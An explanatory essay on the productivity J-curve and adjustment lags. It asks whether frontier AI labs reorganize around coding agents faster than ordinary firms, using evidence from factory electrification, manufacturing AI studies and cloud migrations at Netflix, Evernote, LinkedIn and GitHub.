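# Whether AI labs adjust to new tools faster than ordinary firms

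## Adjustment lags and the productivity J-curve

An organization that gets a powerful new tool seldom produces much more right away. Most of the benefit comes only after its people learn the tool and it changes processes that were developed around older ones. The adjustment lag is the time from when an organization gets a tool to when its output shows most of the gain the tool allows. This lag has been several years for computers in large companies, and it was decades for electric power in factories.

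The length of the adjustment lag for AI matters most at the frontier labs, the companies and divisions that train the most capable AI models (chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind). These labs use their own models to write software and do research. They are small and highly technical, build the tools themselves and compete hard, so they may adjust much faster than ordinary software companies, which employ many programmers but train no frontier models. If they do, a reported speed-up at a lab means something different from the same speed-up elsewhere.

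### The four stages of adjustment

An adjustment has four dates. First use comes when someone in the organization begins to do real work with the tool. General use comes when most of the people who could benefit from the tool use it routinely. Reorganized work comes when the organization has changed its processes, roles and systems to suit the tool. The output gain comes last, when finished output, rather than just activity, shows most of the improvement. A survey of how many employees use a tool can date general use, but not reorganized work or the output gain.

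Years can pass between these dates, and the causes of delay change along the way. Early on, the obstacle is often old equipment that still works, since few owners scrap a working plant or program for a better one. Once everybody has the tool, each organization still has to find out by trial how best to organize work around it. The changes also depend on one another. New software may help only if job descriptions change too, and a company that makes one change without the other can do worse than before. Even after a reorganization, a bottleneck may limit the pace of the whole process, so that speeding up the other steps helps little. Code review is the bottleneck at many of the 718 firms studied in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026).

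Software organizations have gone through several such adjustments in the past two decades. Cloud computing means renting computing power and storage over the internet instead of running one's own data centers. Continuous delivery means keeping software ready to release, so that small changes can go out at any time after automated tests, where a company might once have saved up months of changes for one large release. DevOps joins the people who write software with those who run it, and relies on automated testing, release and monitoring. Much of the daily work passes through pull requests, in which a programmer proposes a change to shared code and colleagues review it, then merge or reject it. The newest of these tools is the coding agent, an AI system that edits files, runs code and tests, and works through a programming task with little direction.

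A company can start using any of these in an afternoon. It can rent a server in minutes, for example, but may still need years to rebuild programs that were written to run on a particular machine in a particular building.

### How the J-curve arises

Economists call the usual course of such adjustments a productivity J-curve. Measured productivity dips or stalls after a new technology arrives, while firms put effort into reorganizing, and rises later. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) formally models this pattern. It addresses general purpose technologies, such as steam power, electricity and computers, which spread widely, keep improving and prompt further inventions. It also addresses a puzzle Robert Solow posed in 1987, when computers seemed to be everywhere except in the productivity statistics.

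Their example is a company that decides to take orders online. It moves some of its people from their current work to building an ordering system, hiring for new skills and teaching customers to order online. The company pays these people the same wages as before but produces fewer finished goods. Measured output falls while measured inputs stay the same, so the company looks less productive. In the meantime, it is investing in new processes, skills and internal software, intangibles that rarely appear in the accounts as an asset. Once the ordering system begins to earn money, the accounts show more output from the same recorded workers and machines. Because they omit the intangible asset that helped produce this output, the company now looks more productive than it is.

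The size of the error follows from a short formula. Total factor productivity is the part of output that the quantities of labor and capital do not explain, and for a single type of capital the gap between its true and its measured growth is

true growth − measured growth = (λ/z − 1) × (zI/Y) × (g_I − g_K)

Here λ/z is the value of a dollar of new equipment once installed, counting the unrecorded work and disruption of installing it. The second factor, zI/Y, is the share of measured output spent on such equipment. The last is the growth rate of investment, g_I, minus the growth rate of the capital already in place, g_K. Suppose, for illustration, that every dollar of equipment requires two dollars of unrecorded work, that purchases take 2 percent of output, and that investment is growing 20 percentage points faster than the capital stock. Measured productivity growth is then 0.8 points a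 year too low. As the technology matures, investment grows more slowly than the capital stock, so the last factor turns negative and measured productivity growth is too high. The error is zero when the two growth rates are equal.

*The Productivity J-Curve* (2021) uses stock prices to estimate the value of hidden assets, reasoning that investors pay for useful assets even when accountants leave them out. After correcting for intangibles tied to computer hardware and software, the published version puts the level of US productivity 15.9 percent above the official figure at the end of 2017. A revised working-paper version gives 11.3 percent for the end of 2004, and in it Brynjolfsson and colleagues judged the effect of AI "small but growing". These estimates assume that share prices are a fair guide to the value of what companies have built, which is a strong assumption in a technology boom.

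In this theory, the dip is largely a measurement error, because some of what the company produces goes uncounted. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that the losses can also be real. It matched two Census Bureau surveys of American manufacturers, for 2017 and 2021, with records of how the businesses performed. A one-standard-deviation increase in AI use was associated with total factor productivity that was initially 1.33 percent lower. A second method, meant to isolate the causal effect, estimated a loss of about 44 percent, but only for businesses on the margin of adopting AI. McElheran and colleagues do not apply that figure to digitally advanced firms. Stocks of half-finished goods rose at the plants that used AI. At older establishments, about half of the loss was associated with managers abandoning structured practices that had worked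 well before. Early adopters that survived the dip then grew faster on average, and younger firms fared better than older ones throughout.

That last finding is mildly encouraging for the AI labs, since OpenAI and Anthropic are young companies. But it comes from factories that use AI mostly to predict and classify, so it can suggest only that age matters. DORA, a research program that surveys software teams, has found J-curves in work more like the labs' own.

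The best older evidence on the length of the lag inside individual companies concerns computers. Brynjolfsson and Hitt (2003), in *Computing Productivity*, followed 527 large US firms from 1987 to 1994. Over one-year intervals, computers contributed about as much to output as a normal return on their cost would predict. Over intervals of five to seven years, the contribution was up to five times as large, so an evaluation after one year could have missed most of the benefit.

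### Factory electrification

The economic historian Paul David gave the best-known illustration in 1990 by comparing Solow's computers with the electric motor. Before electricity, one steam engine or water wheel turned shafts under a factory's ceilings, and belts carried the power down to the machines. The machines had to stand in rows along the shafts, in an order determined by the power supply, and the whole network turned all day even if only a few machines were running.

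Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, dates the probable first use of an electric motor to drive factory machinery to 1883. For years afterwards, owners replaced the steam engine with a motor but kept the shafts, belts and pulleys. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in 1895, a single motor in the basement drove 1,200 looms that way. Factories then adopted "group drive", with a motor for each cluster of machines, and eventually "unit drive", with a motor for each machine. Only unit drive let engineers arrange machines in the order in which materials moved through them. It also let them build lighter single-story factories, because there was no overhead shafting to support, and stop one section without stopping the rest.

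David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, attribute the slow pace of factory electrification before the 1920s largely to the unprofitability of replacing plants that still worked. Damron, in *Gains from factory electrification*, similarly finds that established manufacturers in North Carolina between 1905 and 1926 did not get the full benefit because they had already sunk money into older technology. Expertise was also scarce. David, quoted in Pethokoukis (2023), *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT*, stressed that the details had to be worked out factory by factory, which slowly built up "a cadre of experienced factory architects and electrical engineers".

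Total factor productivity in US manufacturing grew by less than 1 percent a year for about three decades, then by more than 5 percent a year between 1919 and 1929. Electricity was only part of the cause. David and Wright point out that the price of power from utilities had fallen, and that industrial wages relative to other prices were 50 to 70 percent higher after 1920 than a decade earlier, which gave employers a strong reason to use labor better.

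On the four-stage scale, electricity reached first use in 1883 and general use around 1919, when it supplied just over half of factory power. Reorganized work and the output gain both came in the 1920s. Most of the forty years therefore passed before general use, while owners waited for old buildings to wear out. Coding agents don't require new buildings, so if they have a long lag, most of it should come after general use, while companies reorganize their work.

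### A numerical illustration

A small model shows how much the length of the lag matters. It is an illustration and not an estimate of any real organization. Output relative to its level before the tool arrived is

output = (1 − s)(1 + g·a), with a = 1 − e^(−t/τ)

The share of labor spent on reorganizing is s, the full gain the tool allows is g (g = 1 means a doubling), and the fraction of the adjustment completed after t years is a. The constant τ sets the pace of adjustment. An organization completes about 63 percent of its adjustment after τ years and about 95 percent after 3τ years. In this example, two organizations have the same tool (g = 1) and each spend a fifth of their labor on reorganizing (s = 0.2), so they differ only in pace.

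| Time since the tool arrived | Output if τ is 4 years | Output if τ is half a year |
|---|---|---|
| At once | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 3 months | 0.85 | 1.11 |
| 6 months | 0.89 | 1.31 |
| 1 year | 0.98 | 1.49 |
| 2 years | 1.11 | 1.59 |
| 4 years | 1.31 | 1.60 |

The slow organization takes about 14 months to return to its starting level, while the fast one takes seven to eight weeks, so quarterly figures might not show its dip. Both approach 1.6 while a fifth of the staff keeps reorganizing, and both would reach 2 if those people then returned to ordinary work.

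Adjusting faster probably means losing more output at first, which the table doesn't account for. In the model of Brynjolfsson and colleagues, a firm gives up more and more output the faster it tries to invest, which is one reason companies cannot copy a rival's methods overnight. If the fast organization had to put 40 percent of its labor into reorganizing instead of 20, its output would start at 0.60 of its old level and recover after six and a half months, still well ahead of the slow organization. The result also depends on how much the tool can raise output. When reorganizing takes 20 percent of labor (s = 0.2), a tool that allows a gain of 25 percent or less cannot lift output above the old level until the reorganizing stops, however quickly people adapt.

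### What a measured speed-up means

If the adjustment lag is long, a speed-up measured today understates what existing tools will eventually yield, and output would keep rising for years even if nobody released a better model. If the lag is short, today's measurement already includes most of the gain, and further acceleration has to come from better tools.

Economists disagree about how much AI has already raised US productivity. In February 2026 Brynjolfsson said the country was moving from investment in AI to a "harvest phase", as Ma (2026) reported in *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*. His evidence, according to The Decoder, was productivity growth of about 2.7 percent in 2025, against an average of 1.4 percent over the previous decade. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026)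 find that AI has had little effect on aggregate productivity so far and attribute the recent pickup to factors that predate the spread of generative AI, though they expect large effects in time. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) places AI-assisted software development at the bottom of the productivity J-curve.

A single disappointing number cannot show whether adjustment lags are to blame, though they are an easy explanation for any such number. In the model above, an organization with τ of four years and a tool that will double its output stands at 1.11 after two years, with about three-fifths of its adjustment still to come. An organization with τ of half a year and a tool that allows a gain of only 40 percent also stands at 1.11 after two years, but it has finished adjusting.

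The dates of the four stages help distinguish such cases. If a company rebuilt its work around coding agents a year ago and its output has been flat since, it has probably already gained most of what it can from the tool. If its programmers all use agents but still plan, review and release software as they did before, a modest speed-up is weak evidence of what its eventual output will be.

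## Why AI labs might adjust quickly

The argument that frontier AI labs adjust quickly to new tools has four premises. The labs are small, so few people have to agree before work changes. Their staff are highly technical, so they need little training to use a programming tool. The labs build the tools themselves, so they can fix any problems that get in the way. And they compete so hard that a lab that delayed reorganizing would soon fall behind.

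The premises also reinforce one another. Suppose a coding agent produces changes faster than people can review them. An ordinary company might ask its supplier for a better review feature and wait. At a lab, an engineer may be able to write the feature herself, or ask the people who train the model to improve its reviewing, and her managers have a strong reason to let her. If this is typical, a lab should take months to go from general use of a tool to reorganized work and then to higher output, while other companies take years.

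### Who has made the argument

Forecasters of AI progress have made versions of this argument for some time, often for other reasons. Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization, estimated how long AI would take to go from being able to automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks to being able to automate all of them. His model assumes no delay between developing an AI system and deploying it. He doesn't expect large delays in AI research because that work does not face customers, so it meets fewer regulations and less resistance from people who distrust AI. He doesn't give the labs' size or skill as a reason.

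His definitions nevertheless allow for some delay. He counts AI as able to "readily" perform a task if adapting the workflow would be profitable and an organization that made this a priority could finish within a year. A lab could therefore spend most of a year reorganizing around a system that already counts as usable in his model. Davidson also lengthened his final estimates by roughly 30 percent, partly to allow for delays in deploying AI in AI research and in moving people to new tasks. His median for tasks in software and hardware research was five years, compared with 4.3 in the simulations, so he expected these delays to be modest.

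More recent arguments are based on the labs' particular position. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on the governance of AI systems that companies use internally, predicted that AI companies would find it increasingly effective to apply their systems to their own research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives several reasons why this research may be automated before most other work. It is mostly digital and has many clear measures of success, automating it would give a company a major competitive edge, and AI companies have unmatched data on their own workflows and expertise in them. The clear measures may matter more than they seem to, because teams can test new ways of working faster when they can quickly tell whether a method is better.

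By November 2026, *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) judged from public evidence that the labs were close to handing all execution of research work to AI. But research output may not rise as fast as AI use. OpenAI, for example, expects its overall research progress to lag behind its usage figures because AI research has many potential bottlenecks.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) suggests that labs may need more automation just to maintain their current pace. If new advances get harder to find, a lab could adjust perfectly and still show no acceleration. The paper also points out that the most informative data, such as internal productivity metrics and records of code changes, are private. Public evidence comes largely from researchers who have an incentive to emphasize AI's contribution.

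### The case for slow adoption

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* draws on past technological revolutions, in which adoption was slow and uncertain. In slides based on this work, Narayanan distinguishes methods, products, early adoption and, finally, adaptation. Large language models are a method, an AI code editor is a product, and individuals who make simple apps with AI are early adopters. He sees a big gap between models and products, and warns that evaluating a model does not show whether the products built on it are useful. On this view, models can improve within months, but organizations change only as fast as people revise their roles, rules and habits.

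Their argument concerns the whole economy, and much of the path from a new model to its use is shorter inside a lab. One company makes the model, turns it into a product and employs some of its first users. It needs no regulator's approval to change how its programmers work. But it still has to adapt, and its employees have roles and habits too.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that coding assistants came into wide use among software developers within one to four years of release. Healthcare AI systems that matched human diagnosis in research settings often needed another three to five years for regulatory approval, integration into clinics and the training of doctors. The comparison favors AI labs, which face few of these hurdles. It also shows that tools can take years to reach general use even among technically skilled people in lightly regulated work.

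The disagreement is mostly about what delays firms in adjusting to new tools. Labs should adjust much faster than other firms if the delay comes mainly from regulators, customers and the work of turning models into products, but they have less of an advantage if most of it comes from people working out new ways to work together.

### Early access and fast adjustment

AI companies often use new models in their own research before releasing them to the public, according to *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. This head start can easily be mistaken for fast adjustment, because a lab that has had a tool for three months longer than an ordinary firm will be further along even if it adjusts no faster.

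The model from the previous section can separate the two effects. If an organization gets a tool h years before its public release, the share of the adjustment it has completed t years after the release is

a = 1 − e^(−(t + h)/τ)

The table uses the same two illustrative paces as before (τ of four years or half a year) and a three-month head start.

| Organization | At release | 3 months later | 1 year later |
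|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, no head start | 0% | 6% | 22% |
| Slow, with head start | 6% | 12% | 27% |
| Fast, no head start | 0% | 39% | 86% |
| Fast, with head start | 39% | 63% | 92% |

Three months after the release, the slow organization with a head start is twice as far along as the one without. Someone surveying them then might conclude that it adjusts twice as fast, although both adjust at the same pace. After a year, the head start adds only five percentage points, while the faster pace adds 64.

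Early access to new models helps a lab more if they arrive so often that nobody finishes adjusting to one before the next comes out. The lab would then always have a better model than its customers. Its output might be higher for that reason alone, and its customers would catch up if the lab stopped improving its models.

To measure adjustment, one has to count from the date each organization got the tool and, as far as possible, compare organizations with the same tool. If a lab's lead disappears when time is counted this way, the lead came only from early access. The cleanest test would use tools that labs and other companies got at the same time.

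Companies with the same access to an AI tool can use it to very different degrees. OpenAI's *Introducing B2B Signals*, which covers the company's business customers, reports that leading firms send 16 times as many messages per worker to its coding agent, Codex, as typical firms do. OpenAI concludes that access no longer explains the differences between companies. OpenAI sells Codex, and messages measure activity rather than output, so this doesn't prove that heavy users produce more. But it does suggest that the typical customer is a poor benchmark for a lab. Some ordinary companies may be adjusting nearly as fast as the labs.

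### Small size and youth

A small organization has fewer people to retrain and fewer teams to coordinate while it changes. But a large company has more reason to pay early for a new process or internal tool, because developing one costs about the same whether a hundred people will use it or ten thousand.

In *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a mandatory census survey of about 28,500 American plants and found that 22.8 percent used any AI in 2021, with larger plants more likely to use it. In their longer study of the productivity dip, McElheran and colleagues estimate that labor productivity was about 40 percent higher at plants without AI when other plants in the same company used it. That figure comes from the same kind of method as their 44 percent loss for marginal adopters, so it is equally uncertain as a guide to the typical firm.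 Still, a big company can apparently learn in one place and benefit in another, which might help Google more than its smaller rivals.

The evidence that youth helps is better. McElheran and colleagues detected no productivity loss from AI at plants less than 25 years old, but their estimate for marginal adopters implies a loss of about 68 percent at older plants. The older plants abandoned practices such as having front-line workers review performance figures and keeping everyone aware of production targets. Young plants presumably had fewer such routines to lose.

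The same study followed about 55,000 manufacturing firms between 2012 and 2017 and found a similar pattern with much smaller effects. Its published coefficients imply that AI use was associated with higher productivity at firms younger than about 13 years and lower productivity at older ones. If the same threshold applies to AI labs, Anthropic (founded in 2021) and OpenAI (2015) are still below it, while Google (1998) is above it. OpenAI would pass it around 2028.

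*Economies Before Scale* (Jin and McElheran, 2025) studies a technology closer to coding agents. It covers more than 26,000 American manufacturing plants a year from 2006 to 2014, and distinguishes between computing services that plants bought from outside and computers they owned. The outside services included the cloud, but the data do not separate it from the rest. At plants no more than five years old, spending 1 percent more on outside services was associated with 0.007 percent more sales from the same other inputs, which implies about half a percent more sales for double the spending. Older plants gained nothing on average. The young plants' gain appeared only after 2009, around the time that cloud services became mature enough for business use.

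Outside services also helped young plants survive. Nearly tripling spending on them (a one-unit increase in its logarithm) went with a 4.9 percent lower risk of closing, while the same increase in owned computers went with a 4.6 percent higher risk. Jin and McElheran attribute the pattern to uncertainty, because a young business doesn't yet know what it will need and can cancel a service more easily than it can recover the cost of a machine. Size explained the results less well than uncertainty did. Older plants in unpredictable industries also gained from outside services, as did new plants that established companies opened in industries new to them. A new unit inside an old company may therefore share some of the advantages of a startup.

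The effect of size may also depend on how a company pays for a tool. *Scaling Up to the Cloud* (2024) cites research showing that larger firms generally benefit more from information technology, but notes that cloud services can replace costly fixed investments and let firms expand or shrink with less risk. Companies can also pay for coding agents as they use them, which removes one of the usual disadvantages of being small.

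The factory studies are better evidence that young firms have an advantage than that small firms do. They measure productivity and survival rather than the length of a lag, so they don't show whether young firms adjust faster or just lose less at the start. The cases can help test these explanations. If Google DeepMind, which belongs to a much larger and older company, reorganizes as quickly as Anthropic, neither size nor age can matter much. If a lab keeps the same pace while its staff multiplies, small size was not the reason for that pace. If young software companies that train no models adjust as fast as the labs, young companies in general have the advantage.

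### Technical skill

Cohen and Levinthal (1990), in *Absorptive Capacity*, gave the standard account of why skill should help. Absorptive capacity is a firm's ability to recognize the value of outside knowledge, take it in and put it to commercial use. They argued that it depends largely on what the firm already knows about related subjects, so a company that does its own research also gets better at using other people's. In their survey data on American manufacturers, firms' research spending responded to how hard outside knowledge was to learn. This is evidence that firms invest in research to learn, but it does not show how much time an expert firm saves when it adopts a tool.

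They also wrote that people who share specialized knowledge communicate easily with one another but may fail to take in ideas from elsewhere. A lab of machine learning researchers may understand a coding agent well but know little about releasing software to millions of customers.

Evidence on whether expertise helps firms adjust to AI is mixed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists limited technical expertise, inadequate computing infrastructure and the cost of integration as obstacles for small and medium-sized businesses. In the factory survey, about 12 percent of plants named a lack of AI expertise as a barrier. McElheran and colleagues found that plants which did not report this barrier used AI more, but their labor productivity was about 6 percent lower than that of otherwise similar plants. Expertise seems to have led these factories to adopt AI sooner without protecting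 them from the dip in productivity. The measure is crude, since it relies on plant managers' opinions of their own staff, but the result is a reason not to assume that people who understand a technology will also reorganize well around it.

Having skilled programmers could explain why a lab adjusts faster than a hospital. It is a weak explanation for why a lab would adjust faster than an ordinary software company, which has skilled programmers too, unless knowing how models are trained helps people use them. Code review still delayed many of the firms Chen and Stratton studied, even though those firms had plenty of programmers.

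Comparing teams within a single lab would help test whether skill speeds adjustment, because everyone there can use the same models from the same day. If it does, researchers and engineers should reorganize their work well before legal or sales staff do. OpenAI reports that its researchers' use of coding agents is growing faster than that of its other teams, which is consistent with this but only measures use. If the technical teams adopted agents almost at once but kept planning, reviewing and testing in the old way for as long as programmers elsewhere, that would be evidence against an effect of skill.

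### Building one's own tools

When a tool's users and builders work for different companies, they rely on sales calls, bug reports and product plans to share what the users need and what the builders can make. A lab that uses its own tools can avoid most of this. It can also change both the tool and the way it works so that they fit together.

The economist Eric von Hippel, in *Lead Users* (1986), studied customers who invent what they need. Lead users have needs that the rest of the market will have months or years later, and they expect to gain a lot from meeting them. Urban and von Hippel (1988) tested the idea by surveying 136 users of software for designing printed circuit boards. Of the lead users, 87 percent had built their own system, compared with 1 percent of the others.

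The labs fit this description well because they need agents that can carry out long research tasks and stand to gain greatly from them. But the survey shows who builds tools, not who reorganizes quickly once a tool exists. Lead users have a solution earlier because they made it, so part of their advantage is again early access.

Building tools also takes time from people who would otherwise be producing something else, and a tool built today can become an outdated system that the lab has to replace in five years. Jin and McElheran found that owning computers raised the risk of closure at young plants, which shows that early commitments can go wrong, though a server is much harder to change than an internal program.

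Of the four premises, this one best distinguishes the labs from other software companies. Many of those are also small, skilled and under pressure, but they don't train the models behind their coding agents. Supporting the premise would take evidence that a lab ran into an obstacle, changed its model or agent to remove it, and worked faster soon afterwards. The premise would be weaker if most of the labs' delays came from things a better tool can't fix, such as waiting for computing power to run experiments or for managers to decide what to work on. It would also be weaker if outside companies, starting from the day they got the same agent, reorganized just as quickly as the lab that built it.

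### Competition

A manager with a comfortable lead can put off a disruptive change. A company facing strong competition has more to lose by waiting, so it may accept a temporary drop in output. Davidson similarly notes that competition could limit deployment delays in strategically important fields.

*Trade Induced Technical Change?* (Bloom, Draca and Van Reenen, 2016) tested the effect of competition on firms in twelve European countries from 1996 to 2007 by comparing those whose products faced more or less competition from Chinese imports. Imports might have grown where firms were already declining, so the paper also used the removal of import quotas after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, which exposed some products more than others. The firms facing more Chinese competition increased their patenting, use of information technology and productivity. The paper attributes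 14 percent of Europe's technology upgrading between 2000 and 2007 to this competition.

About half of the effect came from change within firms, and the rest came from jobs moving to firms that were already more advanced. An industry under pressure can therefore modernize faster than any one firm in it, because the less advanced firms shrink. There are only a handful of frontier labs, so the relevant half is the change within firms.

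Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020), in *Foreign Competition and Domestic Innovation*, found the opposite in the United States, where manufacturers facing more Chinese imports produced fewer patents. Competition may have reduced their profits so much that they cut back on research. The European result is the more plausible guide to AI labs, because the labs are competing to lead a growing market rather than to survive in a shrinking one. However, neither study looked at anything like an AI lab.

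Pressure can also delay reorganization. A team racing to release a model may have nobody to spare for rebuilding its test system, even if the rebuilding would, within a few months, save more time than it took. The firms that cope best may be those that seek growth through new products and markets. In the manufacturing data, McElheran and colleagues found smaller initial losses at these firms, but not at firms that competed on cost.

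If competition makes labs adjust faster, they should reorganize soon after a rival gains an advantage by doing so, even if this visibly disrupts their work. Evidence that teams postponed reorganizing because of a release deadline would count against this idea. So would slow adjustment at ordinary software companies in equally competitive markets, since they have the same reason to hurry.

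## Cloud computing at Netflix and other software companies

Netflix had a highly technical staff and strong competition, two of the four advantages that might make AI labs adjust quickly. It still took more than seven years to move its streaming service from its own data centers to Amazon's cloud, Amazon Web Services (AWS). Evernote, which makes a note-taking app, moved to Google's cloud in about 70 days. Much of the difference is because Netflix rebuilt its software during the move, while Evernote seems to have mostly moved its existing software.

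LinkedIn and GitHub help test another premise, that companies adopt a tool faster if they build it themselves. Both ran their own data centers, and both belong to Microsoft, which sells a cloud service called Azure.

### Netflix's rebuild

In August 2008 a corrupted database stopped Netflix from shipping DVDs for three days. In its own account of the migration, Netflix says this failure led it to decide to leave its data centers. A company expands the kind of database Netflix used by moving it to a bigger machine, and when that machine fails, everything that depends on it stops. Netflix wanted to spread its systems over many machines so that it could add more as it grew and keep running when some failed. It chose AWS for its scale and range of services.

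When Netflix moved to Amazon's servers, it rebuilt virtually all of its technology, starting from different assumptions about how computers fail. Copying every program unchanged, which Netflix calls a "forklift" move, would have been easiest. Netflix decided against it because it would have kept the old weaknesses. For example, a program that stops when one database fails would still do so on Amazon's servers.

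Netflix had to change both its databases and how it stored data in them. It had used relational databases, which typically store each fact once, in tables that refer to one another. It switched to NoSQL databases, which can spread records over many machines more easily. It also "denormalized" its data, storing the same information in several places so that a program could fetch what it needed without combining tables. This makes reading faster, but programmers then have to keep the copies consistent themselves and rewrite any program that relied on the old database for consistency.

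Netflix also split one large program, a monolith, into hundreds of small ones called microservices, which communicate over a network. In a monolith, one team's change can break another team's work, so someone has to coordinate releases. Once each team had its own service, Netflix could drop central release coordination, along with budget approvals and waits of several weeks for hardware. Teams made their own decisions using self-service tools and released changes through continuous delivery. Separate services would have helped much less if every release had still needed central approval.

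Netflix had moved most systems, including everything customers used directly, before 2015. It moved billing and the management of customer and employee data last because it wanted a secure and durable way to do so. This order makes sense because charging a customer twice does more harm than losing a film recommendation. According to Tech.co's *Implications of Netflix's Completed Cloud Migration*, the company had planned to finish in the summer of 2015. Tech.co links the delay to the decision to rebuild nearly everything, but most of the rebuilt systems were already running by then, so billing and data are the more likely cause of the last few months' delay.

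Netflix shut down the last data center equipment it used for streaming in early January 2016. Its move to the cloud had taken seven years, partly because cloud services were still new. Amazon had begun renting out servers only in 2006, and Netflix reports problems early in the migration. The young factories that Jin and McElheran studied also gained from outside computing services only after 2009. A company that started later could buy a more mature service and learn from what Netflix had published.

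Netflix first used the cloud at some point after August 2008, though its account gives no exact date. It reached general use, which for a migration means that most of a company's systems run in the cloud, by the end of 2014. Netflix rebuilt its systems as it moved them, so reorganizing work was not a separate step after general use. That reorganization was complete by January 2016. If that date marks 95 percent of the adjustment in the illustrative model from the first section, τ was about two and a half years, which is closer to the slow organization in that example than to the fast one.

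The output gain from cloud computing came gradually. Netflix says its availability rose steadily toward 99.99 percent, which allows less than an hour of downtime a year. Its computing cost per stream start fell to a fraction of what it had been. Netflix could add thousands of servers within minutes, and on January 6, 2016, it launched in more than 130 new countries.

Netflix's growth figures are weaker evidence, because streaming was new in 2007 and would have grown quickly in any case. Increment reports that hours streamed grew a thousandfold between December 2007 and December 2015, while membership grew eightfold. Netflix claims more narrowly that it could not have installed its own servers fast enough to keep up, which is plausible at that rate of growth.

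### Evernote's 70 days

In September 2016, Evernote announced that it would move its service to Google Cloud from its own data centers, which it had used since 2008 (Darrow, 2016, *Why Evernote Is Giving Up on Its Data Centers for Google Cloud*). Evernote described its servers as "expensive to maintain, slow to upgrade, and difficult to scale", according to Light Reading's *Why the Evernote Elephant Packed Its Trunk for Google Cloud*. It planned to start the move on October 10 and finish in six to eight weeks.

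Evernote's move to the cloud took 70 days, two weeks longer than the upper end of its plan. The company said such a project could easily take nine to twelve months, CIO Dive reported. It moved more than 3 petabytes of data, including 5 billion notes, first in small batches and then in larger ones. The main part of the move took about ten days in December, according to CIO.

Google sent a team of engineers to work with Evernote's staff, according to IDG News Service's *Here's how Evernote moved 3 petabytes of data to Google's cloud*. Some user attachments still had to move when Evernote announced the result in February 2017. The 70 days also leave out some later adjustment, because the team ran into new limits once real users were working on Google's machines, despite extensive testing and simulation.

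Seventy days is too short for a rebuild like Netflix's, so Evernote almost certainly kept most of its software. In a post quoted by Geeky Gadgets (2017), the company compared the result to a new house that "may not look all that different" but has a stronger foundation and new plumbing. Evernote may well have gained better performance and spent less time on servers, but there is no sign that its teams changed how they developed or released software.

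### LinkedIn's shelved move

Microsoft bought LinkedIn in 2016 and said in 2019 that it would move LinkedIn to its own cloud, Azure, and close LinkedIn's data centers. In a June 2022 memo, LinkedIn's chief technology officer, Raghu Hiremagalur, said LinkedIn would pause the project, called Blueshift, so that Microsoft could give the resources to outside customers. He cited "incredible demand" for Azure and LinkedIn's own growth (Newsio 2023, reproducing CNBC's reporting).

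Executives told staff the project was on hold, not entirely canceled, according to the trade publication DCD. Techzine's *LinkedIn snubs Azure migration, wants to hang on to its own tools* reported that by December 2023 LinkedIn was serving its members mainly from four data centers of its own and investing in another. It used Azure for some tasks, including machine translation and video delivery, according to Tech Monitor.

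The memo's reason flattered Microsoft and may not be the whole explanation. Techzine's headline points to another reason, LinkedIn's attachment to its own tools. LinkedIn had designed some of its own hardware and invested heavily in its data centers before Microsoft bought it. Like the factory owners who kept their steam engines, it had working equipment that it had already paid for.

Even so, the memo identifies a cost that people tend to overlook when they make the argument about AI labs. When a tool is scarce, a company that sells it gives up revenue by using it internally. AI labs build the tool themselves, but they still face this choice when they divide computing power between customers and staff, even if they can decide in favor of their staff.

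### GitHub's move to Azure

Microsoft has owned GitHub, the largest site for storing and sharing code, since 2018, but GitHub kept its core service in its own data centers for about seven more years. In 2025 Microsoft decided to move the service to Azure and bring GitHub into its AI organization, according to Techzine's *Microsoft moves GitHub to Azure servers*. GitHub had placed its first copy of a code repository in Azure that August.

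Coding agents were creating code much faster than GitHub had planned for. In October 2025 GitHub began a plan to expand its capacity tenfold, but by February 2026 it had concluded that it needed thirty times the capacity. Its own data centers were running short of power, and new equipment was hard to get.

Azure's share of GitHub's traffic then rose quickly. The figures below are from GitHub's monthly availability reports. The main program is GitHub's monolith, and Git traffic is people and agents downloading and uploading code.

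| 2026 | Main program's traffic on Azure | Git traffic on Azure |
|---|---|---|
| February | 8% | not given |
| May | 40% | 30% |
| June | 45% | 43% |
| July | 53% (reads only) | 47% |
| August | 64% (reads only) | 54% (reads only) |

GitHub (2026) reported in its May update that it had more than doubled its effective capacity in four months. But an incident on May 21 showed that the new environment wasn't ready for more traffic, and GitHub paused the increase in traffic for about a month, according to its June 2026 availability report. The company then required proof that the system was healthy before each further increase. It missed its June target of serving half of Git traffic from Azure. The Stack's *Microsoft-owned GitHub says it'll move 50% traffic to Azure by July* had reported an earlier goal of half of all traffic by July. The main program passed the halfway mark in late July, but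 only for reads.

Database reads are easier to move than writes, because any up-to-date copy can answer a request to view data, but a change has to go through a primary copy that keeps the others in agreement. In its July 2026 availability report, GitHub set a third-quarter target of 70 percent of reads and 30 percent of writes. It also said it could see a way to move its main site's production traffic out of its own data centers by the end of the year. According to its August report, GitHub first ran a production database primary on Azure on August 11 and moved two more on August 27.

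On October 9 GitHub's chief operating officer, Kyle Daigle, said the migration to Azure was roughly 60 percent complete, according to *Microsoft 2.5* (Foley, 2026). Twelve days later White and Dye (2026) announced in *The bridge to agent-scale Git infrastructure* that Azure held a copy of 99.99999 percent of GitHub's repositories. That figure measures only how many repositories had been copied. Most had two of their five copies in Azure, which served about half of Git traffic, according to ServerNews' *GitHub перевела 99,99999 % репозиториев в облако Azure* (2026). For most of the past year, Azure had absorbed the growth while the load on GitHub's own data centers stayed stable, as would happen if traffic doubled and Azure took half of it.

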